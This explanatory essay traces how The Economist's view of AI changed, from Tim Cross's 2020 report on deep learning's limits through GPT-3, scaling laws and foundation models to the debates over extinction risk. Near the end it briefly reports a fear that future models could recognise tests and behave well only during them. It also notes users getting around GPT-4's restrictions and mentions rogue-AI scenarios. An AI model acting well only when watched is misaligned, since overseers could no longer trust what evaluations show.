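# How The Economist's view of AI changed after its 2020 report on the technology's limits

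## What did The Economist argue about AI in June 2020?

In its June 13th 2020 issue, The Economist published "Artificial intelligence and its limits", a set of articles in which the journalist Tim Cross argued that AI had run into limits that only another breakthrough would lift. He thought fears that it would cause mass unemployment or human extinction were overblown. Within three years, the newspaper was saying that AI might transform whole economies and might be dangerous.

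Most Economist articles carry no byline. A leader is an unsigned editorial that gives the newspaper's own opinion, and a briefing is a long unsigned article that explains a subject, often alongside a leader. The paper also publishes four Technology Quarterlies a year, each a long report on one technology, signed by its author. The judgements in the June 2020 Technology Quarterly are therefore primarily those of Cross, who wrote it, though they appeared under the paper's name. It is unclear whether a leader on the subject ran in the same issue. Irving Wladawsky-Berger, a former IBM executive who reviewed the coverage on his blog, counted seven articles and mentioned no leader.

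### Deep learning, and what the paper had thought of it

Most of the AI that Cross discussed was deep learning, a way of training neural networks. A neural network consists of many layers of simple calculating units, and each connection between units has an adjustable strength, called a parameter. To train a network to recognise cats, engineers feed it a labelled picture, compare its answer with the label, and adjust each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the answer less wrong. They repeat this with thousands or millions of pictures. The network's rule for recognising cats comes from these examples, not from a programmer, and is spread across its parameters. The idea is decades old, and in *From Not Working To Neural Networking* (2016) The Economist attributed its belated success to better training techniques, the billions of documents and images on the internet, and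 the discovery that graphics chips made for video games suited the calculations.

The Economist had already considered how to "worry wisely" about AI in May 2015, after Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates had all warned about it. It wrote that deep learning was powerful but narrow, and that machines with superhuman minds and interests of their own were a very long way off and might prove impossible. It still thought it prudent to prepare, with outside scrutiny of AI systems and an off-switch, but took comfort that people already live with powerful autonomous entities such as bureaucracies, markets and armies. Calum Chace, a writer on AI, praised its explanation of deep learning but thought the lack of will and awareness in the computers of 2015 was a poor reason not to worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work.

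By October 2019 The Economist was using the driverless car as its main example of AI's limits. In an unsigned opinion piece, which the Star Tribune reprinted as *So where are all those driverless cars?* (2019), it pointed out that most people learn to drive in a few dozen hours, while the cars of Waymo, Google's sister company, had practised for over 10m miles and still fell short. It argued that machine-learning systems were brittle because they learned only from existing data and struggled with anything new. It called recent progress "transformative" but said that humanlike general intelligence "remains distant". In the June 2020 report, Cross largely made the same argument at greater length.

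### The seven articles

The report went online on June 11th 2020, two days before the date of the print issue. Its parts were:

- *An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in*, the opening essay, with the whole argument in brief
- *Businesses are finding AI hard to adopt*
- *For AI, data are harder to come by than you think*
- *The cost of training machines is becoming a problem*
- an article on AI in medicine
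- *Driverless cars illustrate the limits of today's AI*
- *Humans will add to AI's limitations*, on the technology's future

Cross began with forecasts of AI's economic effect. PwC, a professional-services firm, expected AI to add $16trn to the world economy by 2030, more than China's output in 2018; McKinsey, a consultancy, said $13trn. Private investment in AI rose from less than $1bn in 2009 to $40bn in 2018, according to the charts that accompanied the opening essay.

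Cross accepted that the technology worked. It ran search engines and unlocked phones. In 2016 a system built by DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, had beaten one of the world's best Go players, years or even decades earlier than experts had expected. Researchers had just used AI to pick 100 candidate molecules, one of which was a potent new antibiotic. Cross called machine learning a general-purpose technology, "capable of affecting entire economies", a category that also includes electricity.

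The Economist argued that the grandest promises about AI had not come true. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, said in 2016 that "we should stop training radiologists", since computers would soon do their work better and more cheaply. Four years later the world was short of radiologists. Doctors and officials were fighting covid-19 mostly with telephone calls, existing drugs and plastic screens. MMC, a venture-capital fund, had studied European start-ups that called themselves AI companies and found that 40% did not seem to use any AI.

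Cross sorted the causes into practical problems, which slow the adoption of AI without necessarily reducing its potential, and a weakness in the algorithms, which limits what they can do. Money and patience can solve the practical problems.

### The practical limits

Amazon's cashier-less Go shops showed how hard it can be to find data. To teach cameras to follow an item from shelf to bag, Amazon needed videos of people shopping, but no such collection existed. It sent its own staff into test shops, and its engineers then used graphics software to create virtual shoppers who did awkward things that the real ones had not yet done on camera. Cognilytica, a consultancy, told Cross that wrangling data takes up about 80% of the time in a typical AI project, and much of that work is labelling. MBH, a Chinese firm, employed more than 300,000 people to label faces, street scenes and medical scans.

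Even when data exist, they can mislead. In 2018 researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital network in New York, found that a system for spotting pneumonia on chest x-rays did markedly worse at hospitals outside its training data. The system had learned to identify which hospital each scan came from, partly from small metal tokens in the corner of the image. One hospital in the training data had far more pneumonia than the others, so identifying the hospital helped the system guess the diagnosis, but this didn't work on scans from anywhere else.

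Training data can also introduce bias. America's National Institute of Standards and Technology tested nearly 200 facial-recognition algorithms and found many of them significantly less accurate on black faces than on white ones. IBM had found that over 80% of the faces in three widely used training sets had light skin. Amazon abandoned a recruitment tool in 2017 because it favoured men. The tool had been trained on the CVs of past successful applicants, and the workforce was mostly male. Amazon had tried to stop the system from using sex as a factor, but hobbies and previous jobs can indicate an applicant's sex. Even a sound model can become less accurate when people's behaviour changes. Buying a one-way air ticket was a good sign of fraud until the pandemic began and many innocent people did it at once.

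The cost of computing was another obstacle. Training was getting cheaper for simple applications but much more expensive for the most advanced models. OpenAI, an American AI laboratory, estimated that the computing power needed to train those models had risen 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, doubling about every three and a half months. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, would give only an eightfold rise over six years. Cross cited an estimate from the University of Massachusetts Amherst that training one language-processing system cost about $3m. Jerome Pesenti, Facebook's head of AI, put the electricity bill alone for training one of its most complex models at several million dollars. Facebook could afford such sums but start-ups could not, which was one reason investors liked them less than other software firms.

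Chipmakers saw an opportunity in specialised AI chips, a market that KPMG, an accounting firm, valued at $10bn and thought could reach $80bn by 2025. Graphcore, a British start-up, placed memory beside the processing cores to avoid moving data back and forth. Its co-founder, Nigel Toon, reckoned that its chips were between ten and 50 times more efficient than graphics chips. Cross also considered quantum computers and chips modelled on the brain, which uses about 20 watts, compared with about 15,000 for one large AI chip from the start-up Cerebras. Neither technology looked likely to help soon, so researchers would have to make do with existing hardware just as Moore's law was fading.

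Firms outside the internet industry had found AI hard to use even when they could pay for it. In a Boston Consulting Group and MIT poll of nearly 2,500 executives, seven in ten reported little or no impact from their AI projects so far, and 40% of the companies with significant investments had no business gains. Fortune's *Why most companies are failing at artificial intelligence* (2019) explains that higher sales, lower costs or a new product all counted as business gains, so the test was fairly generous. In a PwC survey, the share of bosses planning to deploy AI across their whole firm fell from 20% for 2019 to 4% for 2020, and the share who said they already used it in several areas fell from 27% to 18%.

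People at PwC interpreted these figures differently. Cross quoted one who thought bosses were getting over a bout of irrational exuberance. In *AI Advances in 2020 to Come Slow But Steady*, RTInsights reported that Anand Rao, who led the firm's AI work, thought the drop in plans showed that executives better understood how much they would have to change.

Cross's own explanation was that large organisations change slowly, and that bosses had taken the internet giants as a model even though their own problems were messier. AI does well when the task is clear and the rules are fixed, but much of ordinary business is open-ended, so people have to finish or check the work, which reduces the savings. Some of the programmers and executives he consulted advised starting small, for example by predicting when an engine will need maintenance. Even the internet giants relied on people, and when they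 sent their moderators home during the pandemic, some warned that their automatic filters would make more mistakes.

Medicine had all of these difficulties. In a 2018 study, an AI system from DeepMind read retinal scans and made the correct referral decision 94% of the time, matching human experts. Pearse Keane, an eye doctor, cautioned that turning such a demonstration into a working system takes time. According to the Healthcare Economist blog's account of the article, patient records have to be in a standard format before a machine can use them, privacy law restricts who may share them, and doctors find it hard to notice when a system is wrong if it cannot explain its conclusion.

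### The deeper limit

Cross went back to driverless cars to show the weakness in the algorithms. Starsky Robotics, a self-driving lorry firm in San Francisco, had closed in March 2020. Its founder, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, blamed impatient investors and a recession in trucking, but most of all the technology, which he called "a sophisticated pattern-matching tool". The rest of the industry was also behind schedule. Musk had promised "complete autonomy" by 2018 (2017, according to the 2019 piece), and Cruise, owned by General Motors, had planned to launch robotaxis in San Francisco by 2019. In 2018 an Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

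Rodney Brooks, an Australian roboticist, gave Cross the technical reason. Deep learning is a statistical method that uses training data to link inputs to outputs. Engineers call situations that are rare in those data "edge cases", and driving involves many of them, such as a horse escaping onto the road, a light aircraft landing on a highway, or a man running out in a chicken suit. People cope with these without much thought, but a network has few or no examples to go on. More miles of practice reduce the number of surprises but don't eliminate them.

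Laboratory evidence supported the same conclusion. Computer-vision systems made mistakes when snow partly covered lane markings. A handful of stickers could make a car misread a "stop" sign as a 45mph speed limit. Another system labelled a motorbike seen at an odd angle as a parachute or a bobsled. Seltz-Axmacher said that many people had expected the last 10% of the work to be harder than the first 90%, "but not that it would be ten thousand times harder".

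Mary Cummings, who directed a laboratory on humans and autonomy at Duke University, explained that when the signals from the eyes are ambiguous, a person reasons downwards from general knowledge of how the world works. AI systems mostly worked upwards from the signals alone, which left them "fundamentally brittle". Cross called the result "an artificial idiot savant" that excelled at well-bounded tasks but was liable to go badly wrong on unexpected input. It lacked what researchers, for want of a better term, call common sense.

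Cross's other example was machine translation. In 2018 researchers asked Google's system to translate the word "dog", repeated 18 times, into Yoruba, a west African language, and then back into English. The result was a prophecy about the Doomsday Clock and the return of Jesus. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, took this as proof that the system had no concept of a noun, let alone of nouns referring to things. It had only statistical rules for turning strings of letters in one language into strings in another. Cross acknowledged that a machine translator can be useful without being as good as a professional, and that Google had since adjusted its system. But he thought the lack of understanding put "an upper bound" on the usefulness of chatbots and personal assistants. Cummings thought it could rule out safety-critical uses such as driving altogether.

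Researchers who agreed on AI's limits disagreed about how to overcome them. Yoshua Bengio, another founder of deep learning, had told a conference in December 2019 that current systems needed far more data than people to learn a new task and still made "really stupid mistakes". Christopher Manning of Stanford wanted richer data, since a baby hears tone of voice, follows its parents' gaze and handles objects, while a language model gets only text or speech. Brooks wanted some structure built in from the start, like animals' instincts. Marcus wanted to combine deep learning with symbolic AI, the approach of the 1980s, in which programmers wrote down logical rules and categories by hand.

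After the three proposals, Cross gave one paragraph to an opposing view from Richard Sutton, of the University of Alberta and DeepMind. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton argued that researchers had repeatedly tried to build human understanding into their programs, only to be overtaken by simpler methods with more computing power. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The lesson is bitter for researchers because their insight into a problem turns out to matter less than the speed of the machine. Sutton wrote that the contents of human minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that people should not try to put them into machines.

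### The verdicts

Cross gave most of his conclusions in one paragraph near the end of the opening essay. In the closing article, he returned to the chance of an "AI winter", a period in which disappointed hopes lead to funding cuts.

| Subject | Cross's judgement in June 2020 | Ground for it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and assistants | Limited in how useful they can become | Statistical methods give "a shallow appearance of understanding" |
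| Driverless cars | Delayed, and "may never arrive at all" | Roads change constantly, and edge cases defeat the software |
| Jobs | Fears for radiologists and lorry drivers "seem overblown" | The machines lack reasoning and common sense |
| Economic growth | A China's worth of extra GDP looks "implausible" | The technology is limited and firms adopt it slowly |
| Human survival | Fears "seem overblown" | No separate argument |
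| Another AI winter | "Unlikely" in its full-blown form | Billions of people already use AI every day |

The Economist was more certain about some limits than others. It said driverless cars "may never arrive", but stated the limit on chatbots with a flat "will". It gave human survival half a sentence, in which it called the people who worry about it "doom-mongers". Cross seems to have reasoned that if AI cannot replace a lorry driver, it can hardly threaten the species. The leader-writers of 2015 had also thought the danger remote, but they had spent several paragraphs on how to prepare for it.

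Cross had precedents for an AI winter. In the 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist, built the perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks. The US Navy funded it, hoping for a computer that would one day walk, talk and be conscious. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in a book that the perceptron could not do some elementary tasks, and work on neural networks dwindled for a decade. The British government cut off almost all its AI funding in 1973, and symbolic AI went through its own boom and bust in the 1980s. Some researchers told Cross that the enthusiasm at the time looked like a stockmarket before a crash. He expected a milder "autumnal breeze", because this time the technology was widely used.

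He added that people would also limit AI themselves, because of its strengths as well as its failings. In February 2020 a Dutch court had ruled on privacy grounds against SyRI, a system that searched government records for signs of tax and benefit fraud. About half of Americans told pollsters they would refuse to install a contact-tracing app. In China, where the state used facial recognition to police Xinjiang, 74% of survey respondents disliked the growing use of the technology to identify people. AI seemed for the moment to be creating some jobs. Facebook employed 15,000 people to moderate content alongside its algorithms, twice as many as in 2017.

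Apart from the forecast about the winter, the verdicts in the table depend on the condition that opens Cross's paragraph, "Without another breakthrough". He did not say what would count as one. Brooks, Manning and Marcus were all looking for a new idea about how machines should learn, and if they were right, the limits would hold until somebody had it. In Sutton's view, all that was needed might be more computing power, whose 300,000-fold growth is described elsewhere in the report as a cost. Two weeks before the report came out, OpenAI had described GPT-3, a language model far larger than its predecessors.

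## What did GPT-3 show in 2020, and how did the paper first judge it?

OpenAI posted its research paper on GPT-3 on May 28th 2020. On June 11th, the day Cross's report went online, OpenAI (2020) announced that outsiders could ask for access to the model through an API, a service that lets other people's software send text to the model and get text back. OpenAI let few people in at first, so users' examples did not spread across social media until mid-July. When Cross's report appeared, nearly all the public evidence about GPT-3 was in OpenAI's own paper.

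### Learning from a prompt

GPT-3 is a large language model, a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a model with 175bn parameters, more than 100 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2, but almost the same design. The researchers trained it on about 300bn tokens (words or parts of words) from web pages, books and Wikipedia. At each point, the model gave a probability to every possible next token. The correct token was already in the text, so nobody had to label the data.

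Researchers then usually adapted a language model to a particular job by fine-tuning it, or training it further on thousands of labelled examples of that job. Brown and colleagues wanted to avoid this step. Such examples are hard to collect, as Amazon had found with its shops, and a network trained on a narrow set can learn accidental patterns, as the pneumonia system had done with the metal tokens on x-rays.

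In few-shot learning, the user writes a prompt containing a few solved examples and an unsolved one, and the model continues the text without any change to its parameters. One of OpenAI's prompts was for LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage. The prompt starts with "Alice was friends with Bob. Alice went to visit her friend", followed by a blank, an arrow and the answer, "Bob". The next line is "George bought some baseball equipment, a ball, a glove, and a", followed by a blank and an arrow but no answer. The model must infer from the first line that it should fill the blank with one word, and from the second that the word is probably "bat". Most of OpenAI's actual prompts contained between ten and 100 examples.

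GPT-3 got 76.2% of the LAMBADA passages right without any examples and 86.4% with them. The best earlier model had scored 68%. Examples made the smallest model in the study do much worse, so the ability to use them seems to have come with size.

The pattern was similar in arithmetic. GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, 80.2% of three-digit ones and about a quarter of four-digit ones. A version with 13bn parameters got about half of the two-digit additions right. To check whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers, Brown and colleagues searched its training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found 17. Some of its mistakes came from failing to carry a one, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation.

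GPT-3 also answered 71.2% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, against 68% for a specially trained system that could look things up in 21m documents. When OpenAI asked Americans to tell GPT-3's short news articles from human ones, they were right 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

GPT-3 also failed at many tasks. It could not spell words backwards, and it did badly on some tests of whether one statement follows from another. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a story or a set of instructions, it scored 79.3%, compared with 95.6% for people. A software bug had left some test questions in the training text, and retraining the model without them would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues estimated that these questions made little difference to most scores.

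### The scaling laws

OpenAI had reason to expect a larger model to do better. In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported how a model's error depends on its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. They measured error by the "loss", which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. They trained models with anything from 768 to 1.5bn parameters and found that the loss followed a power law. For model size, the formula is:

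L(N) = (Nc / N)^0.076

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and Nc is a constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^-0.076, or about 0.95, a cut of about 5% whether the model starts with a million parameters or a billion. The exponents for data and computing power are 0.095 and 0.050, so ten times the data lowers the loss by about 20%, and ten times the computing power by about 11%, as long as nothing else limits the model. The exact shape of the network, such as its number of layers, hardly mattered.

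Ten times the computing power brought only an 11% improvement, but that improvement was predictable. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend ending, although they pointed out that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero. Brown and colleagues extended the trend to about 100 times more computing power with GPT-3 and found only a slight departure from the predicted curve. These scaling laws are still standard teaching, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses them to explain how developers can estimate a model's improvement before an expensive training run. Later research changed the advice on how to use the computing power, because it found that the biggest models of the time had been trained too little for their size.

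The scaling laws predict a model's average error in guessing the next token, but not which skills it will have at a given level of error. Most of the argument about GPT-3 in 2020 was over how much that error had to do with the model's skills.

### The argument over GPT-3

The research paper drew little attention at first. The day after it appeared, The Next Web's *OpenAI's new text generator writes sad poems and corrects lousy grammar* (2020) reported that OpenAI had "quietly unveiled" the model. On June 10th the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that "discussion is still in its early stages", in a post read out on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast as *The Obligatory GPT-3 Post* (2020). *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a survey of the field, even dates GPT-3's unveiling to July 2020, when the public examples began to circulate.

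Some people who did read the research paper were unimpressed. Within days, the blogger nostalgebraist (2020), an enthusiastic user of GPT-2, called it disappointing, arguing that GPT-3 was just a bigger GPT-2 and that everybody already knew bigger models did better. OpenAI had given the model 50 solved sums before asking for another. Anyone who can add needs far fewer to see what the task is, so nostalgebraist doubted that the test had much to do with learning. On SuperGLUE, a standard set of language tests, GPT-3's score hardly rose after the first example.

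One experiment did impress nostalgebraist. OpenAI told GPT-3 that to "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, and the model wrote a sentence about a little sister who got excited and "started doing these crazy farduddles". Developmental linguists give children tasks like this, and Gary Marcus, one of the critics in Cross's report, had focused on the same kind of thing in criticising GPT-2. OpenAI published only six examples of the task.

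A reader replied that OpenAI had predicted larger models would have more general abilities, and had now confirmed it. nostalgebraist answered that the loss fell smoothly but the scores on individual tasks did not. On several tasks, including most of the reading-comprehension tests, scores had almost levelled off by 175bn parameters and were still well below those of fine-tuned models.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen looked at the same graphs and concluded that scaling might be most of what AI needed. Gwern sent out the argument with the newsletter *May 2020 News* (2020) and has since revised it as *The Scaling Hypothesis*, so some of the wording is newer. The essay starts with what a model has to learn to predict text. Early in training, the model learns which letters and words are common, then which words tend to occur together, then grammar. The remaining errors are things like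 ice cream that melts in a freezer, or a character who is alive in one sentence and dead ten sentences later. To avoid those, the model has to keep track of the things the text describes.

Such errors barely affect the loss. Gwern estimated that always choosing the right pronoun for "Janelle", instead of guessing between "he" and "she", lowers a model's loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, compared with people's total error of around 0.7 bits at predicting text. Gwern therefore thought that the last small reductions in loss would bring the abilities that most resemble reasoning. Critics of driverless cars said that only real reasoning could deal with rare situations. Gwern replied that, if so, a model that learned to deal with them must have learned to reason.

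Gwern had not found this argument convincing before GPT-3, because learning to reason from text might take more text than exists, or a different kind of network. Gwern had expected the gains to be fading by 100bn parameters, but they weren't. Gwern wrote "I don't know" in the essay's question-and-answer section when asked what a still larger model would learn.

The two sides sometimes used the same words. Cross had called AI "an artificial idiot savant". Gwern called GPT-3 "an idiot savant of text", but added that in people only a small biological change separates the condition from normal intelligence.

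They also saw the cost differently. Gwern put the cost of training GPT-3 at about $5m, and thought $10m-100m would pay for a model with trillions of parameters. That was very little for a government, though a lot for a university laboratory. *Are We in an AI Overhang?*, a post Slashdot carried in July 2020, estimated that Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20bn a year on research and another $20bn on capital investment. Any of them could have spent $1bn on a model 100 times larger than GPT-3.

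Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thought that GPT-3 lacked something more basic than size, an internal model of the world, and so could not do reasoning that needs one. *Did a Person Write This Headline?*, a magazine article from 2020, reports that GPT-3 struggled with her questions about analogies. Brown and colleagues had given it 374 multiple-choice analogies from an old American college-entrance exam, and it scored 65.2%, above the applicants' average of 57%. Picking the best of five word pairs may be easier than answering Mitchell's questions. Her results were good evidence that GPT-3 reasoned unreliably, but they could not show whether a larger model would too.

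### What a journalist could have known in June

By June 11th a careful journalist could have read the scaling laws, public for more than four months, and the GPT-3 paper, public for two weeks. These showed that the method Cross thought was running into limits was still improving at the rate OpenAI had forecast. Yoshua Bengio had complained that AI needed far more data than people to learn a new task. GPT-3 could pick up some tasks from a handful of examples, though only after reading more text than anyone could in a lifetime.

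Nobody knew whether a lower loss would eventually bring reliable reasoning, and a journalist who called researchers in those two weeks would probably have heard little to justify rewriting a long report. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written in 2022, Gwern recalled that the consensus had been disappointment. It is fairer to criticise Cross for treating the growth of computing power mainly as an expense, when Kaplan and colleagues had already measured in earlier work how much it lowered the loss.

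### The Economist's verdict in August

In July testers used GPT-3 to write stories, songs, guitar tabs and working web-page layouts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's boss, said "the GPT-3 hype is way too much." MIT Technology Review ran the headline *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*. The economist Tyler Cowen was more hopeful. In *The case for GPT-3*, on the blog Marginal Revolution, he wrote that it was "generally good at common sense", which Cross had found missing from AI.

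The Economist published "Bit-lit", also titled *A new language-generating AI can be eerily human-like*, in its issue of August 8th 2020. The article opens with a comic poem by GPT-3 about Elon Musk's tweets, in the style of Dr Seuss. The newspaper found the results impressive. It described a detective story starring Harry Potter and a tool that made rude messages polite, and reported that readers struggled to tell the model's news articles from real ones.

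The Economist made the same diagnosis as in June. "Statistical word-matching is not a substitute for a coherent understanding of the world", it wrote, and it quoted Mitchell in support. GPT-3 had written that "it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to 17". Michael Nielsen, a researcher in AI and quantum computing, had asked it about an open problem in quantum computing and received a confident answer. When he pressed for an explanation, GPT-3 repeated four times that it did not have time to give one. The Economist also blamed the lack of understanding for the racist and misogynistic text GPT-3 produced when given prompts such as "black" or "woman".

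These were real faults, but the newspaper's account of how the model worked made them look more conclusive than they were. It described a language model as a record of how often some words follow others, using "red" and "rose" as its example. According to Gwern, a model learns which words go together early in training, and the question was what it learns afterwards. The Economist mentioned neither few-shot learning nor the arithmetic, which were the best evidence in OpenAI's research paper that GPT-3 might be doing more than matching words.

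Yet in the last paragraph The Economist wrote that language had overtaken vision as the branch of AI that needed the most data and computing power, and that "the returns to scale show no signs of slowing". That was hard to reconcile with the June report. The Economist expected a larger model to overtake GPT-3 soon. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) summarises a discussion among researchers, several of whom also expected much larger models to keep acquiring new skills.

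The Economist brought up scale when discussing prejudice, because the more text a model needs, the harder it is to check what the text contains. The newspaper did not consider whether steady returns to scale might weaken its own diagnosis or be the breakthrough that Cross had said AI needed. It called GPT-3 "the latest advance" in a much-studied field, and did not describe models of this kind as a breakthrough until June 2022, in *Artificial intelligence's new frontier*.

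## When did the paper change its view, and what reasons did it give?

The Economist changed its view in the issue of June 11th 2022, two years to the day after Cross's report went online and almost six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In a leader, it called large AI models "a breakthrough" and compared their likely effect to that of the Industrial Revolution, except that AI would reach "high-status brainwork". It used the term "foundation models" for large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The paper gave one of these models only the leader's title and put the resulting collage on the cover of its American and Asian editions.

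The Economist briefly addressed the old doubts, noting that the rising cost of training had "prompted worries that the technique was reaching its limits" and that some people had feared an AI winter. But larger models kept gaining abilities, and the paper wrote, "Nobody knows where the limit lies."

It did not say whose worries these had been. Neither this leader nor the briefing beside it mentions the June 2020 report. The main articles of 2023, 2025 and July 2026, discussed below, don't mention it either. The Economist may have gone back to the report elsewhere, perhaps on a podcast, but in these articles it never says that it changed its mind. It gives reasons for taking the new models seriously, and readers have to infer how those reasons relate to the limits Cross described.

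### The evidence the paper cited in 2022

The Economist's 2022 briefing, *Huge “foundation models” are turbo-charging AI progress*, traced the breakthrough through three events. In 2017 researchers at Google and the University of Toronto described a new design for neural networks that looked at a whole passage at once instead of reading it word by word. Google then used the design in BERT, a language model with 110m parameters, considered big in 2018. Many researchers had believed adding parameters was reaching the point of diminishing returns, but models like BERT kept improving as they grew. "It was flabbergasting," said Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI. The third event was GPT-3, which The Economist called "the revelation".

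Cross wrote in his June 2020 report that AI would stay limited "without another breakthrough". The Economist later said that the conceptual breakthrough had come three years before the report, and that the model that revealed its importance had come out two weeks before it. In August 2020 the paper wrote that returns to scale showed no signs of slowing.

By June 2022 the paper had two more years of results to consider. Google's PaLM, with 540bn parameters, could explain jokes. DeepMind's Gato could play video games, control a robotic arm and write text. Copilot, a programming assistant based on GPT-3, was supplying a third of the code of developers who used it in the most important programming languages. The briefing's writer had also tried the tools. Copilot failed to program a carousel of Economist covers set to Wagner, and a writing assistant trained on the writer's last 100 articles offered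 phrasing that was "often duff" but sometimes helped to finish a paragraph. Working products probably persuaded the paper where graphs of falling error had not, although it never said so.

### Which of Cross's limits did the reasons answer?

Cross had counted the cost of computing among the obstacles to progress, and by 2022 it had risen. Training PaLM cost more than $10m, over three times the figure Cross had cited for a language system, and Nvidia executives were talking about models that would cost $1bn. But if each larger model could do more, the expense was no longer a sign that the method was reaching its limits. The Economist now worried that a few companies or governments might end up controlling the technology, since even Stanford could not afford the necessary supercomputers.

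The shortage of labelled data had a more direct solution. Because the text supplies the correct answers, as it had for GPT-3, developers could train on much of the internet without labelling it. This method, called self-supervised learning, also works for pictures and molecules. It removed the bottleneck that had created work for the 300,000 Chinese labellers Cross had mentioned, but it didn't remove prejudice from the data. When researchers gave GPT-3 the opening of a joke about two Muslims walking into a bar or some other place, its continuations were violent much more often than they were for other religions. The Economist thought such prejudice was worse in a foundation model than in an ordinary one, because other people would build on the foundation model.

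The Economist countered the claim that AI lacked understanding by pointing to emergent abilities, skills that appear as a model grows without anybody having designed them. Its examples were addition, writing code and matching a proverb to a situation. Engineers build pocket calculators to add, but a language model had picked up the skill from patterns in text.

The biggest change in The Economist's reasoning was probably that it started to judge models by what they could do and no longer treated their lack of understanding as a limit on what they could achieve. The paper did not say this outright, but it can be inferred from how it responded to similar mistakes. In August 2020 it treated GPT-3's remark about jumping to 17 with two rainbows as proof that the model lacked a grasp of the world. In June 2022 it reported that a model asked who won the Nobel prize for physics in 1625 might name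 Galileo, 276 years before the first prize, and commented that people can behave like idiots too. It did not conclude that the models understood anything, but called their output a "simulacrum" of human comprehension that, "whatever the philosophers may say, looks a lot like the real thing".

Cross had also found that firms struggled to adopt AI. Foundation models made this easier in principle, because a company could adapt an existing model instead of collecting data and training its own. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the paper that models had become "predictable to develop". ChatGPT then provided evidence of demand by attracting a million users in its first week and 100m within two months. The Economist gave those figures in April 2023 to explain why the public had noticed AI. They are good evidence against Cross's doubts about chatbots, but weaker evidence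 against his doubts about business, since millions of people can try a chatbot without any firm reorganising its work.

Driverless cars got no answer. The 2022 briefing mentioned them only to say that Tesla was building a huge model for the purpose.

### Danger

The paper became more worried about danger later than it became impressed by the technology, and the two views did not always move together.

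| Year | Capability | Jobs | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Limited "without another breakthrough" | Fears "seem overblown" | Fears "seem overblown" |
| 2022 | A breakthrough with no known limit | More likely to "complement humanity than usurp it" | Models are "light-years" from killer robots |
| 2023 | Talents that surprised the models' creators | Sudden disruption possible, but no sign of it | Not to be dismissed, but mostly guesswork |
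| 2025 | Progress has "spectacularly outrun predictions" | Computing costs could cap many wages | A tail risk that distracts from likelier effects |
| 2026 | Models will "soon" think better than people | The world is "ill-prepared" | Worth reducing "even very slightly" |

The leader's argument against worrying in 2022 was weak. The Economist argued that film terminators are focused and obsessive, whereas foundation models are "fuzzy". But a fuzzy system can still do harm, and the briefing in the same issue quoted people who thought so. Connor Leahy, who helped lead Eleuther, an open-source AI project, described AIs building ever better AIs faster than anyone can react. Ian Hogarth, a British entrepreneur, compared the field to building a supercar before inventing the steering wheel.

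By April 2023 the subject was harder to ignore. The Future of Life Institute, an NGO, had published an open letter, signed by Elon Musk, calling for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced systems. The Economist responded with a leader that repeated its 2015 advice to "worry wisely" and a longer report on the risks, reprinted together as *How GPT models could go wrong* (2023). In the leader, it wrote that extinction scenarios "should not be dismissed", but that all of them involved "a huge amount of guesswork".

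The Economist cited two studies. In 2022 AI Impacts, a research group, asked more than 700 machine-learning researchers about the long-run effects of advanced AI. Their median answer was a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, though 48% of them put the chance at 10% or more and a quarter put it at zero. Ezra Karger, an economist at the Chicago Federal Reserve, and Philip Tetlock of the University of Pennsylvania ran the second study, which compared the forecasts of AI experts with those of "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 that fewer than 5,000 people survived. The median estimate was 3.9% among the experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters.

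The Economist took the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates as a sign that the experts might be exaggerating. People may go into AI because they already think it momentous, and superforecasters are more used to telling small probabilities apart. Both explanations are plausible, but neither shows that the superforecasters' lower number is right, and nobody has a track record in forecasting extinction. Even 0.38% is about one chance in 260, a risk few governments would ignore for any other disaster of the same size.

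The paper rejected the pause as unenforceable and an over-reaction. It pointed out that in many disaster scenarios a rogue AI has unlimited energy, money and computing power, which people could deny it. It also noted that Musk was starting an AI company and stood to gain if rivals stopped work. It did want regulation, "for more mundane reasons than saving humanity", such as bias, privacy and intellectual property. It thought the European Union's proposed law came closest to the right approach, and favoured inspections and compulsory disclosure of how developers train and monitor their systems. It suggested that a body modelled on CERN, the particle-physics laboratory, could watch for graver risks, and that treaties like those on nuclear weapons might follow if plausible evidence of such risks emerged.

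The companion report gave the technical problem more weight than the leader did. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI had trained it on people's ratings of its answers and hired outsiders to try to make it misbehave, but users still found ways around the restrictions. Holden Karnofsky, a former OpenAI board member, feared that future models would learn to recognise a test and behave well only while it lasted. Researchers could look inside only very small models to check for this. The economist Matt Clancy, by contrast, argued that an AI could not improve itself explosively unless it automated research completely, because even the last 1% of human work would hold it back.

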